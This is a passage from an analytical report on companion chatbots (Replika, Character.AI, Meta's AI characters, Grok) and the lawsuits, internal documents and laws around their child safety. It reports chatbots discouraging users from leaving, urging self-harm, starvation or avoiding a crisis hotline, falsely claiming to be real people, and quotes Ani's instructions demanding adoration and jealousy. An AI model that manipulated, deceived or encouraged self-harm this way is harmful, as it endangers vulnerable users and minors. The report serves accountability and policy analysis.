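It is less clear what a safeguard should require. Karpas reports that legislators in nearly every US state have introduced bills on chatbot safety in the last two years, and that most focus on transparency, such as regular reminders that the user is talking to a machine. Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy research group, told her that almost all users already know this, and that knowing it does not change how they respond. The farewell experiment supports Luria's view, because some participants took care not to offend Jessie even though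 they knew it was a chatbot.

A rule requiring apps to accept a user's goodbye would address the behavior more directly. Regulators could test compliance much as the researchers did, by saying goodbye a few hundred times and counting the replies that discourage the user from leaving. They would have to define such replies in advance, because the hook, the most effective of the five tactics, also sounds the most innocent.

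## Replika and Character.AI: companion apps whose product is attachment

Users can come to depend on a companion app even if it never pressures them to stay when they say goodbye. People pay for Replika and Character.AI partly because they have grown attached to a character, and the worst harm that families and regulators blame on these apps also comes from attachment. This makes companion apps the hardest case for safeguards. Epic could add a confirmation step and still sell the same costumes, and Instagram could make accounts private and keep its basic product. But a companion app that stops its characters from acting like lovers may remove what its customers paid for.

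### Replika: sexual chat as a paid feature

Luka launched Replika in 2017 to give each user a single AI companion. In 2020, two years before ChatGPT's release, the app ran on a language model from OpenAI. Artem Rodichev, then Replika's head of AI, said in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) that many users fell in love with their companions and that sexual exchanges were common. Replika then started charging for erotic messages. Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI, recalled distraught users writing on forums that they needed their companions for "managing depression, anxiety, suicidal tendencies".

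OpenAI's safety and policy researchers were already looking at Replika because its use had boomed during the pandemic. One of them, Gretchen Krueger, tested OpenAI's model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger and some colleagues thought it was risky to let Replika use the model, while others argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted. The two companies eventually stopped working together, though Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not report which one ended the arrangement. In 2021, OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content. Krueger says that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen", which is the view of one side in the argument.

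Replika moved to other models and kept selling romantic companions. Reuters reported that it had about 2 million users in early 2023, including 250,000 who paid. An annual subscription cost about $70 and let users make their companion a romantic partner. If all 250,000 paid that price, subscriptions brought in roughly $17.5 million a year.

### Two months in 2023

In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka, the developer of Replika, to stop processing the data of users in Italy. It objected that the app had no working age check and could send sexual replies to children, and warned of risks to emotionally fragile people. Because Replika cannot hold a conversation without processing personal data, the order effectively banned the app there.

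That same month, users around the world found their companions deflecting sexual messages. Eugenia Kuyda, Replika's founder, told Reuters that the change had nothing to do with the Italian order and that she wanted to set safety standards. The worldwide change gives her account some support despite the suspicious timing, because a company that only wanted to satisfy the Garante could have changed the app in Italy alone.

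Many users reacted as if someone had died. Moderators of Replika's Reddit forum posted links to suicide-prevention services. Julian De Freitas, who led the study of farewells, later examined this update with other colleagues. They found that users felt their companion had become someone else, and that this feeling was associated with mourning.

In late March Kuyda let only users who had joined before February 1 switch back to the January version, which included erotic chat. In 2025 the Garante fined Luka €5 million after finding that the company had lacked a valid legal basis for processing users' data in early 2023 and that its age checks were still inadequate. The fine was about a third of the subscription revenue estimated above.

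Replika's users could therefore be hurt both by the permissive product and by its sudden restriction. People who depend on a companion suffer when they lose access to it, whatever the company's reason. Replika introduced its 2020 paywall to make money, and that had caused distress too.

Delaying a safety rule is therefore unusually harmful in companion apps. When Meta postponed private accounts for teenagers, harm continued, but the change did not become more painful to make. A rule against erotic chat barely affects a new Replika user, but it can feel like losing a partner to someone who has used the app for two years. This is a good argument for sparing existing users while protecting new ones, as Kuyda did. That choice was also the most likely to retain paying subscribers, so it is weak evidence of whether she cared more about users or revenue.

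### How Character.AI works and what it earned

Character.AI offers a huge range of characters instead of one companion. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas (not the farewell study's researcher), founded it in 2021. A user gives a character a name, a description and some sample dialogue, and the model predicts what that character would say next. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) cites a report that the app had more than 100 million characters by August 2025. The app is free, but a $9.99 monthly subscription adds extras such as better character memory. The company was in effect selling attachment, because a character that remembers more is easier to get attached to.

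The complaint also cites more than 2 billion minutes of chat a month and more than 20 million monthly users. That is about 100 minutes per user a month, or a little over three minutes a day, but a minority could be using the app very heavily. If 5% of users accounted for half of the time, they would each spend about 33 minutes a day on the app, while everyone else would average less than two. The average is approximate because both totals come from published reports, not the company's own records.

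The company's finances are known from a court declaration by its chief executive, Colin Adams. The technology site 404 Media reported these monthly figures, which Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) repeats:

| | Per month |
|---|---|
| Computing, 2024 | $13.8 million |
| Computing, 2025 | $10 million |
| Computing, January to August 2026 | about $7 million |
| Subscriptions, best month | $2.8 million |
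| All revenue, best month | $5.3 million |

Character.AI's best month of revenue corresponds to about 280,000 subscribers at $9.99 each, or 1.4% of its monthly users. Replika, which openly sold romance, had persuaded one in eight of its users to pay.

Dividing the 2025 computing bill by 2 billion minutes gives half a cent a minute, so a subscription covers about 33 hours a month, or about 67 minutes a day. Subscribers who chatted for longer would have cost the company more than they paid. This suggests that subscriptions alone gave Character.AI a financial reason to keep people attached, but not to keep them talking for hours. In mid-2025 it added advertising, which can earn money from every extra minute.

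### The families' suits

In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI, its founders and Google. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide earlier that year after months of intimate conversations with characters, including one based on *Game of Thrones*. According to her suit, he became withdrawn within a month or two of starting to use the app and paid for the subscription. He wrote in his journal that he could not go a single day without the character he felt he had fallen in love with.

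The journal is strong evidence of attachment. It is harder to show that the app caused his death, because a teenager who is becoming depressed for other reasons may also retreat into an app.

Other families later sued. The parents of Juliana Peralta, who died by suicide at 13 in November 2023, filed their lawsuit in September 2025. Kentucky's complaint cites a *60 Minutes* report that she told characters 55 times that she intended to kill herself, and that the app never alerted her parents or sought help. This failure matters even if the app did not cause her despair, because a crisis alert is meant for anyone in danger. Families in Texas, Colorado and New York alleged that their children had harmed themselves or been drawn into sexual conversations.

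Moderation remained weak after Garcia sued. In *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, Harrison Dupré (2026) recalls finding many characters devoted to suicide. Their profiles often advertised skills in "suicide prevention", but their role-plays romanticized suicide. One character discouraged the reporters from contacting a crisis hotline.

In January 2026 Character.AI agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's, according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). Google settled with Garcia too. Her case therefore ended before a jury could decide whether the app was responsible or a trial could make the company's internal messages public.

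### What the Kentucky complaint establishes

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued the company and its founders that same month, with many passages of the complaint blacked out. On October 7, 2026, he filed the full text. The main claims rest on very different kinds of evidence:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| By March 2025 there were more than 21.6 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them with a declared age under 18 | Company records |
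| A character told a user who was unhappy with their appearance to starve themselves | Chat quoted by the state |
| A character encouraged a user who was thinking about self-harm | Transcript cited by the state |
| A character told a user to jump off a bridge | A user's email to the company's help center, March 2025 |
| The founders wanted to launch as fast as possible | Public interview with Shazeer |
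| The founders knew that the product was unsafe | The state's inference, largely from Google's refusal to release similar chatbots |
| The company put engagement ahead of children's wellbeing | The state's allegation |

The account figures come from Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), which summarizes a later court notice by the states. They probably understate the number of minors, because until late 2025 the app relied on the birthdate users typed in. If 30% to 40% of minors claimed to be adults, as Meta once estimated for Instagram's teenagers, minors held 3 to 3.5 million of the accounts.

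The chats date from 2025, when the company already had the Garcia suit as a warning. Their circumstances are unclear, as Horwitz (2026) notes in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*. The filing alleges that at least some of the users were children, but it does not give every user's age. The email does, however, establish that somebody had told the company about one such reply.

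Horwitz quotes harmful chats from the full complaint, but no internal messages about engagement targets, minors or the number of safety staff. The published evidence that Character.AI sacrificed safety for engagement is therefore much weaker than the evidence against Instagram, where the growth team's forecasts and the resulting delay are documented. The harmful chats show that Character.AI's safeguards failed, but this could have happened because the company feared losing users, because it had too few staff or because filtering a language model is difficult.

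Shazeer's April 2023 interview is the closest evidence of motive. Asked why Google had not released LaMDA, the chatbot he had worked on there, he said large companies worry about "launching products that can say anything". He added that a startup could move faster, and described the plan as "let's just like build this thing and launch as fast as we can". Google's refusal to release the chatbot was a safeguard, which its engineers avoided by leaving. In 2024 Google licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired both founders. A Google spokesman says the company played no part in developing Character.AI's products.

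Kentucky also has to deal with Section 230, the US law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. The state argues that the law does not apply because the company's own model writes the characters' replies. That argument has some support. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that courts have rejected Section 230 defenses for chatbots.

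When Kentucky sued Character.AI, a spokesperson told The Record that the company had been talking to the attorney general's office for months and was "disappointed" that the office had chosen to sue. The company did not immediately answer Horwitz's questions about the full text, but has said it puts its users' safety first.

In *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, Oberoi (2026) tried to reproduce the behavior after the company added safeguards, but could not. This is mildly reassuring, but if one conversation in 200 still went wrong, a tester who held 20 would have about a 90% chance of seeing no problem.

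### The end of open-ended chat for under-18s

On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended conversations with its characters for users under 18 by November 25. Until then, it limited their chat time to two hours a day at first and gradually reduced the limit to zero. Teenagers could still make videos and stories with the characters. Unlike Replika's users, they had almost four weeks' notice, though nobody seems to have measured whether that made the loss easier.

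The company acted under pressure from lawsuits and lawmakers, three years after launching the product. Its earlier safeguards had already reduced teenage use; Dataconomy reports a "noticeable decline" in under-18 users after they were introduced, but gives no figure. No data on how the ban affected usage appear to be public.

Declared minors held about 10% of US accounts. If they also brought in 10% of revenue, losing all of them to the ban would have cost Character.AI about $500,000 a month at peak revenue. By August 2026 the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, and the ban would explain only a small part of that. The true cost was higher if teenagers spent more than adults or if the new age checks caught many minors who had claimed to be older. Even so, the company could probably have afforded this safeguard much earlier.

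Kentucky calls the restriction inadequate because a child can still get in with a fake birthdate. It also objects that the Stories feature lets minors set up romantic and violent scenes between characters. After the announcement, the *60 Minutes* researchers logged in to the app with a false age and clicked past a suicide-help message to continue their chat.

### A safeguard that a buyer could remove

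On October 12, 2026, Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating under court supervision. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) cites "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". The company says legal costs contributed, but its monthly computing bill in 2025 was nearly twice its revenue in its best month ever. It would have lost money even without the lawsuits, so the bankruptcy is weak evidence that safety ruined the business.

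Because it was short of money, the company added in-app purchases in early 2026, in addition to advertising, and tightened the limits on free use. 404 Media describes a community of users almost uniformly angry about the changes. As at Replika in 2020, people attached to a character found that the company could ration access to it.

Two days after the filing, 40 attorneys general told the court that any sale must address child safety and privacy, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They pointed out that the under-18 restriction is voluntary and a buyer could reverse it. They want any buyer to restrict minors' open-ended chats, check ages by more than a self-declared birthdate and remove characters that pose as therapists or doctors. Paying for those measures would lower the price a buyer could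 offer.

The conversations are also an asset. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) reports that 42 attorneys general had moved to block the sale by late November. Users told characters about their mental health, relationships and fears, and the states say a chat history can contain enough detail to identify someone even without a name.

The company expected to complete a sale by early December and said it would close the platform if it received no suitable bid. Closure would protect children from harmful characters more thoroughly than any filter. It would also end every user's relationship with a character at once, as Replika's update did in 2023. But it would affect about ten times as many users and would be unlikely to be reversed.

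### Companion-chatbot laws

California and New York were the first states to write rules specifically for these products. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators to tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. Operators must also have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring the user to a crisis service. The state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations.

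California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, also requires operators to have and publish a crisis procedure. They must identify a chatbot as AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break, and they must take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from showing those minors sexual images or urging them into sexual conduct. Someone harmed by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater.

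The three-hour interval is long for a product that people use for an average of about three minutes a day. Someone who talks to a character for two hours every evening may be deeply dependent on it and never see a reminder. A reminder that the chatbot is not human may achieve little anyway, since Replika's customers mourned a change they knew was a software update.

An earlier version of SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as loot boxes do, or from encouraging them to use the product more. Legislators dropped that requirement before passage. It would have been hard to apply, since almost any entertaining conversation is unpredictable and a friendly question can encourage another message. But it was the part of the bill aimed most directly at the business model. The final law sets rules for how companies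 respond to a user in crisis and doesn't limit how absorbing they can make the product.

On the day he signed SB 243, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. It would have kept minors from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom objected that such broad restrictions might amount to a complete ban on minors' use of the chatbots. About two weeks later, Character.AI announced its own ban on open-ended chat for minors.

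In October 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify users' ages. Unlike Character.AI's voluntary restriction, a legal duty would still apply after a change of owner. The bill would not protect adults, including the paying customers most upset by Replika's update.

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to explain how they make money from engagement, how they design and approve characters, and how they test for harm to children. The FTC did not accuse any of them of breaking the law in the orders, but it asked for the kind of internal evidence about engagement that is missing from the published case against Character.AI.

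## Meta's AI characters: romantic chat and minors

The published case against Character.AI lacks some internal evidence that exists for a similar product at Meta. In the fall of 2023, Meta introduced 28 AI characters on its apps, many of them tied to celebrities. It deleted them within a year, but users went on to make thousands of their own from a Meta template. People talk to the characters in the same inbox they use for friends, and until early 2026 anyone aged 13 or over could do so. Meta has applied different rules to its general assistant, Meta AI.

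### What staff wrote in early 2024

On January 26, 2026, shortly before New Mexico's case against Meta went to trial, emails and messages that the state had obtained in discovery became public. A Reuters story carried in DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) quotes the main ones:

| Date | What the document records | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Giving adults romantic characters who are under 18 is not "advisable or defensible" | Ravi Sinha, head of child safety policy |
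| January 2024 | Safety staff should push to block such characters because they sexualize minors | Antigone Davis, global head of safety |
| February 2024 | Zuckerberg wants explicit conversations blocked for at least younger teenagers, and wants no romance between adults and underage characters | An employee whose name is redacted |
| February 20, 2024 | Zuckerberg wants rules "less restrictive than proposed" and "racier" conversation for adults, explained by "general principles of choice and non-censorship" | Summary of a meeting |
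| March 2024 | Zuckerberg has rejected parental controls, and staff are working on romance chatbots that under-18s may use | Two employees, in messages to each other |

Reuters dates the characters' release only to early 2024, so it is unclear which of these exchanges came before it.

New Mexico argued that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", had rejected its safety staff's recommendations. But Sinha and Davis objected to adults having romantic conversations with underage characters, and according to the February message, Zuckerberg agreed with them. Stone, Meta's spokesman, also argued that the documents suggest the opposite and accused the state of "cherry-picking documents".

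Zuckerberg reportedly wanted looser rules overall than his staff had proposed. His reported limit on explicit conversations did not cover romantic ones that were not explicit, and may not have covered explicit ones with older teenagers. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, thought the approach was unwise. He worried that sexual interactions could become teenagers' main use of the companions, and asked, "Is that really what we want these products to be known for?"

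Parental controls are the clearest case of staff asking for a safeguard and not getting it. One employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off", but that generative AI managers "pushed back stating Mark decision". Zuckerberg wrote none of the quoted documents, and this claim about him came through at least two other people. The managers may have invoked his name to end the argument. However, in its replies reported by Reuters and in Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*, Meta did not deny that he had refused the controls.

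### The content standards

On August 14, 2025, Reuters published two articles about a leaked internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document set rules for Meta's chatbots in more than 200 pages and permitted them to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children. It included sample replies and set a stricter limit on sexual language about children under 13. The Pulitzer Prizes has since reproduced both articles.

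According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards. Some of them may not have read every example in such a long document. But staff and contractors used the standards to decide what was acceptable when they built and trained the chatbots, so a contractor who followed them would have had no reason to mark down a romantic reply to a 14-year-old.

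Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages on romance with children after Reuters asked about them. Stone called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which he said prohibited sexualized role-play between adults and minors. He admitted that Meta had enforced those policies inconsistently. A representative also told Engadget that the passages were hypotheticals and not policy.

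The New Mexico documents make it harder to believe this was a drafting error. By March 2024 staff were working on romance chatbots for under-18s, which suggests somebody at Meta had planned the product the standards later allowed. The separate limit for children under 13 also suggests the writers had thought about age. The writers may still have gone further than executives intended, especially if nobody had defined where romance ends and explicit conversation begins.

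Earlier drafts and approval records could settle the matter. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, Hawley (2025) demanded earlier and later versions of the policy, along with Meta's safety reviews and incident logs. In a September 8 letter, Senator Markey's office (2025) asked how examples get into the document and who approves them.

The Decoder (2025) reported that soon after the leak, Meta changed its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations and discussions of self-harm with teenagers. Meta kept the provisions that allowed false information and romantic role-play with adults, and the standards did not restrict chatbots from claiming to be real people or suggesting a meeting.

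A rule that protected only minors would not have helped Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man in New Jersey whose mind had been impaired since a stroke. In March 2025, "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona that Meta itself had created, flirted with him, told him repeatedly that she was real and gave him an address in New York. He fell while hurrying to catch a train there and died three days later. The transcript shows that he asked several times whether she was real before he accepted the invitation, which is good evidence that the chatbot's claim to be real led him to set out.

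### What Meta's own tests found

At the New Mexico trial in February 2026, the state presented results from Meta's internal safety tests, in which the product failed in nearly 70% of the scenarios involving the sexual exploitation of children. NYU Tandon, the university of the state's expert witness, Damon McCoy, gives the figure as "up to 67%" in its announcement *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots* and attributes it to Meta's "AI chatbots".

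Meta tested an unreleased product, as the title of Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) shows, although that wording could suggest that it tested the characters teenagers were using. The figure is therefore not a failure rate for the released characters. It also doesn't mean that two thirds of ordinary conversations would go wrong, since safety testers usually choose prompts that are likely to cause trouble.

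If Meta withheld the product because of these results, the figure is evidence that its launch check worked. The state's best evidence of a failed launch check would then be the content standards, which classified some of the harmful replies as acceptable. A chatbot that most parents would reject can pass a test that scores replies against such a policy.

Evidence about the released products comes from outside Meta. An April 2025 *Wall Street Journal* investigation, as recounted by Engadget, found that Meta's chatbots could engage in sexual role-play with minors or play a minor themselves. A Meta spokesperson denied that the company had overlooked protections for young people. According to Common Dreams, the advocacy group ParentsTogether Action posed as a 14-year-old and reported that Meta AI encouraged the supposed teenager to pursue a relationship with an adult.

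That August, Common Sense Media (2025), a nonprofit that rates media for families, recommended that nobody under 18 use Meta AI. Its testers found that the chatbots readily promoted self-harm and eating disorders and regularly misled teenagers by claiming to be real. The tests show that the released products could fail badly, but they do not measure how often such failures occurred.

### Usage, speech or competition

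At the New Mexico trial, Linda Singer, a lawyer for the state, blamed Meta's record on child safety on "a corporate philosophy that chose growth and engagement over children's safety" (Lee, 2026, *One in three teens ‘experienced problematic use’ of Meta platforms*). Meta's executives told the jury that the company keeps improving safety without censoring its users. The jury found against Meta that March, but the case was about its platforms as a whole, so the verdict doesn't show why the company made its decisions about chatbots.

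The best evidence that Meta was motivated by usage comes from current and former employees whom Reuters does not name. They had worked on the chatbots' design and training, and said the standards reflected Meta's emphasis on boosting engagement. Two of them said that in meetings in 2024 Zuckerberg scolded managers for rolling out digital companions too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Meta had no comment on this.

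The complaint was probably partly about usage, since people stop using a boring chatbot. But a chief executive might say the same about any dull product, and some restrictions make a chatbot worse without protecting anyone. The quoted documents contain no forecast of lost users like the one Instagram's growth team made about private accounts. Clegg's email shows that at least one executive thought romance could be popular with teenagers, but he meant it as a warning.

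Alison Lee, a former researcher in Meta's Responsible AI division, told Reuters that the best way for companies to sustain usage is to "prey on our deepest desires" for attention and approval. Her explanation is plausible, but she left Meta in 2023, before the decisions in the New Mexico documents, so it is an informed opinion about the industry rather than a firsthand account of those decisions.

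The February 20 meeting summary directly supports the free-speech explanation. However, its wording, that the "narrative should be framed around" choice and non-censorship, concerns how Meta should present the policy, which may differ from the reason for it. Zuckerberg may well believe the explanation, since he had given a similar reason for lifting Instagram's ban on cosmetic-surgery filters. An internal document mentioned growth in the filter case too.

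Four months after Wongbandue's death, a Reuters reporter found that Meta's AI characters routinely proposed themselves as love interests unless the user firmly rebuffed them. Choice is a reasonable argument for letting an adult ask a chatbot for romance, but it is a weaker argument for these conversations, because the users had not chosen romance. Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School also distinguishes between a platform that lets users post troubling material and one that produces the material itself. Meta does not silence users when it restricts its own chatbot.

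The argument also does not explain why Meta refused parental controls. An off switch would have given parents a choice without changing the rules for adults. The quoted messages give no reason for the refusal, not even the possible objection that a 17-year-old should be free to use a chatbot without a parent's permission. Meta may have wanted to keep teenagers using the product or to avoid the delay and expense of building the controls.

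The evidence for a competitive motive is even weaker. No rival appears in the quoted documents, though fear of falling behind companies such as Character.AI could explain Zuckerberg's reported impatience with a cautious rollout. In a 2025 interview, he described the opportunity in terms of demand, saying most people have fewer friends than they would like.

A belief in free expression probably explains part of the decision to loosen the rules for adults. A wish to make the product more appealing better explains the decision about minors, but the evidence for this motive comes mainly from two unnamed people. The documents are better evidence that Meta's leaders knew about the objections than of why they set them aside.

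### The suspension of teen access

On October 17, 2025, Meta announced parental controls like those its employees had asked for the year before. Parents would be able to block individual characters or turn off their teenager's one-on-one chats with all of them, according to *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025). Parents would still not be able to turn off the Meta AI assistant (Fortune, 2025). The employee's message from March 2024 had mentioned a switch for "GenAI", which suggests a broader control than the one Meta promised.

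Meta planned to introduce the controls in early 2026. Instead, on January 23, it announced that teenagers worldwide would lose access to the characters "in the coming weeks", until a new version was ready. The suspension covers users who gave a teenager's birthdate and those Meta's software flags as possibly under 18.

Meta spokesperson Sophie Vogel said the company was already developing new characters for adults and teenagers and did not want to build the parental controls twice, according to The Verge Today. This is a sensible reason for not adding controls to the old version, but it does not explain why teenagers had to lose access in the meantime, since in the fall Meta had left the characters open to them while it worked on the controls.

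Legal pressure is a more likely explanation for the timing. The announcement came three days before the New Mexico documents became public and the week before Meta was due to stand trial in Los Angeles (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). The New Mexico trial was also only days away (The American Bazaar, 2026). Meta has not acknowledged any connection, and Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors two months earlier had given it another reason to act.

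Meta does not appear to have relaunched the characters for teenagers since. ABC News' *Meta settlement sparks social media changes for teens* (2026) lists changes from the August consent judgment, and none of them mentions the characters. Meta says the suspension is temporary.

Since then, Meta has added safeguards to the assistant, which teenagers can still use:

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
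| April | Parents who supervise an account on Facebook, Messenger or Instagram can see the topics their teenager raised with Meta AI in the past week |
| July | Meta announces alerts to parents when a teenager's chats suggest a risk of suicide |
| October | The topic list extends to the separate Meta AI app, where parents can also choose a stricter content setting |

Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026) describes the April change, ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents* (2026) describes the July one, and Hutchinson's *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (2026) describes the October one.

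The topic list shows parents what a teenager asked about, but not the conversation. A parent might learn that their daughter had raised mental health without learning whether the assistant gave her good advice or claimed to be a friend who loved her. The problem with the leaked standards was what they allowed the chatbots to say, which a list of topics doesn't show. The alerts are more useful in an emergency, if Meta's software recognizes it.

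The topic list and the stricter setting also depend on parents using supervision. Meta reports that the number of supervised teenagers in the United States has more than doubled in a year, but the earlier rate on Instagram was well under 1%. Most teenagers therefore depend for protection on the assistant's default setting, which Meta says should keep replies suitable for a film for viewers aged 13 and over.

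## Grok: relaxed limits on sexual content as a way to gain users

The evidence of a motive to increase usage is stronger for Grok than for Meta's chatbots. It includes written instructions for Grok's companion characters to hold users' attention. Elon Musk founded xAI, the company that makes Grok, in 2023. People can use Grok in its own app, on its website or on X (formerly Twitter), which xAI took over. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, has since bought xAI, which is now called SpaceX Super Intelligence.

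### What the Washington Post reported

Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, along with people familiar with Musk's thinking, for *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation published in February 2026. They also obtained internal documents.

In the spring of 2025, xAI asked the staff who help shape Grok's replies to sign a waiver pledging to work with "sensitive, violent, sexual and/or other offensive or disturbing content". Musk left his post in the US government that May and was then constantly at xAI. In meeting after meeting, he championed a metric called "user active seconds", which measured how long people spent talking to Grok.

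Weeks later xAI released Ani, a flirtatious anime-style companion. xAI wrote in her instructions that she expected the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION" and was "EXTREMELY JEALOUS". The instructions for another companion read, "if the convo stalls, toss in a fun question". De Freitas and colleagues could not tell whether the clinging farewells they collected came from designers or from training, but Ani's possessiveness was in instructions that someone at xAI wrote.

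xAI also changed how it trained Grok. It had originally advised staff on several teams to skip sexual material when they reviewed Grok's output, so that the model would not learn to produce it. By the summer of 2025 that had changed, and one employee said their team regularly trained Grok's audio features on sexually explicit conversations.

The support for these claims varies a good deal:

| Claim | Support |
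|---|---|
| Waiver for staff | A copy, and two former employees |
| Musk's push for "user active seconds" | Two people |
| Companions' instructions to hold attention | The instructions themselves, Ani's from source code that the Post verified |
| Earlier advice to skip sexual material | Three people |
| Reversal of that advice by summer 2025 | Two people |
| Grok obeyed about 90% of requests to undress someone | One person's estimate |
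| Repeated warnings from X's safety teams | Two people |
| AI safety team of two or three for most of 2025 | Two people |

Musk, xAI and X did not respond to the Post's detailed requests for comment.

The staffing figure covers only the team responsible for preventing major harms, such as users building cyberweapons. X had separate safety teams, and a small group of senior leaders handled other parts of xAI's safety work. Three of those leaders announced their departures in early December 2025. But the Post's sources said OpenAI and other rivals had dozens of people on teams similar to the one counted.

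The Post infers from the timing, the documents and what former staff told its reporters that Grok's limits on sexual material were relaxed to gain users. It quotes no order from Musk to do this. Dodds goes further than the Post's wording in *Inside Grok's pivot to porn*, writing that Musk "reportedly told engineers to lean into sexual features".

An earlier investigation by Business Insider (2025) supports part of the account. It reported in September 2025 that xAI had made Grok deliberately provocative, with "sexy" and "unhinged" modes and a "spicy" setting for images and video. According to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire* (2025), the reporters interviewed more than 30 current and former workers, twelve of whom described encountering explicit material, including users' requests for child sexual abuse images. The two investigations may share some sources, but these workers spoke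 months before the scandal over Grok's images, so it could not have influenced what they remembered.

### The images of December and January

xAI had public warning too. In June 2025 a post on X about Grok's willingness to undress women in photographs drew more than 27 million views. Inside X, safety teams told management that the company's AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. X's filters mostly caught child abuse material by comparing it with a database of known illegal images, and a newly generated picture isn't in any database. Some staff at X could not work out which team at xAI to contact.

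In December 2025 xAI made its image tools available to everyone with an X account. Users soon applied them to photographs of real people, mostly women. On January 2, Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) reported that Grok had also published sexualized images of minors, apparently violating xAI's policy.

The most widely cited estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that Dodds calls a longtime critic of Musk. It estimated that Grok generated 3 million sexualized images in the 11 days from December 29 to January 8, or about three a second, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children. The Post does not explain how the group reached these numbers. TechCrunch's *Is safety is 'dead' at xAI?* gives a more cautious total of "more than 1 million."

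Others have repeated the figure for children with more certainty than the group did. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. The group gave an estimate, not a minimum, and a sexualized image that appears to show a child may or may not meet a country's legal definition of abuse material. Dodds gives 25,000. Even if the estimate were several times too high, thousands of such images would have appeared in less than two weeks.

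### Restrictions, and what testers found afterwards

The company first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of people who could misuse the tool, and payment details may make an abuser easier to trace. But subscribers could still make the same images. Virginia claimed in a lawsuit that the change "simply made that generation profitable" (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*).

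Later in January, X said it would stop users from creating images of real people in revealing clothing "in jurisdictions where such content is illegal". xAI was to do the same in the Grok app. Because the limit depends on the user's location, it does little to protect a woman in a country with a strict law if the person altering her photograph lives elsewhere.

The Post found that users in the United States could still make such images in the Grok app after the announcement. The Verge found that Grok would still produce intimate images of men, according to Knobloch in *Media report*. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit material still on the platform. Hosting old images is a different failure from making new ones, and PCWPlus' *Bármit is mond Elon Musk*, a Hungarian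 report from September, draws the same distinction. It reported that X had tightened Grok's restrictions, but that checks by the New York Times and a Canadian child protection group still found child abuse material on the network.

Musk has put the responsibility on users. Hinchliffe (2026) reports that he said anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. He also said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok", which is narrower than denying that it sexualized minors. He attributed unexpected results to "adversarial hacking" of prompts. If Grok obeyed nine in ten requests to undress someone, as the Post's source estimated, most users didn't need adversarial prompts to get those images.

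In November 2026 the company called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent". It said it had promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool.

### What regulators have decided

Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok in January. No case over the images in Britain, the European Union or the US states had produced a ruling by early December 2026.

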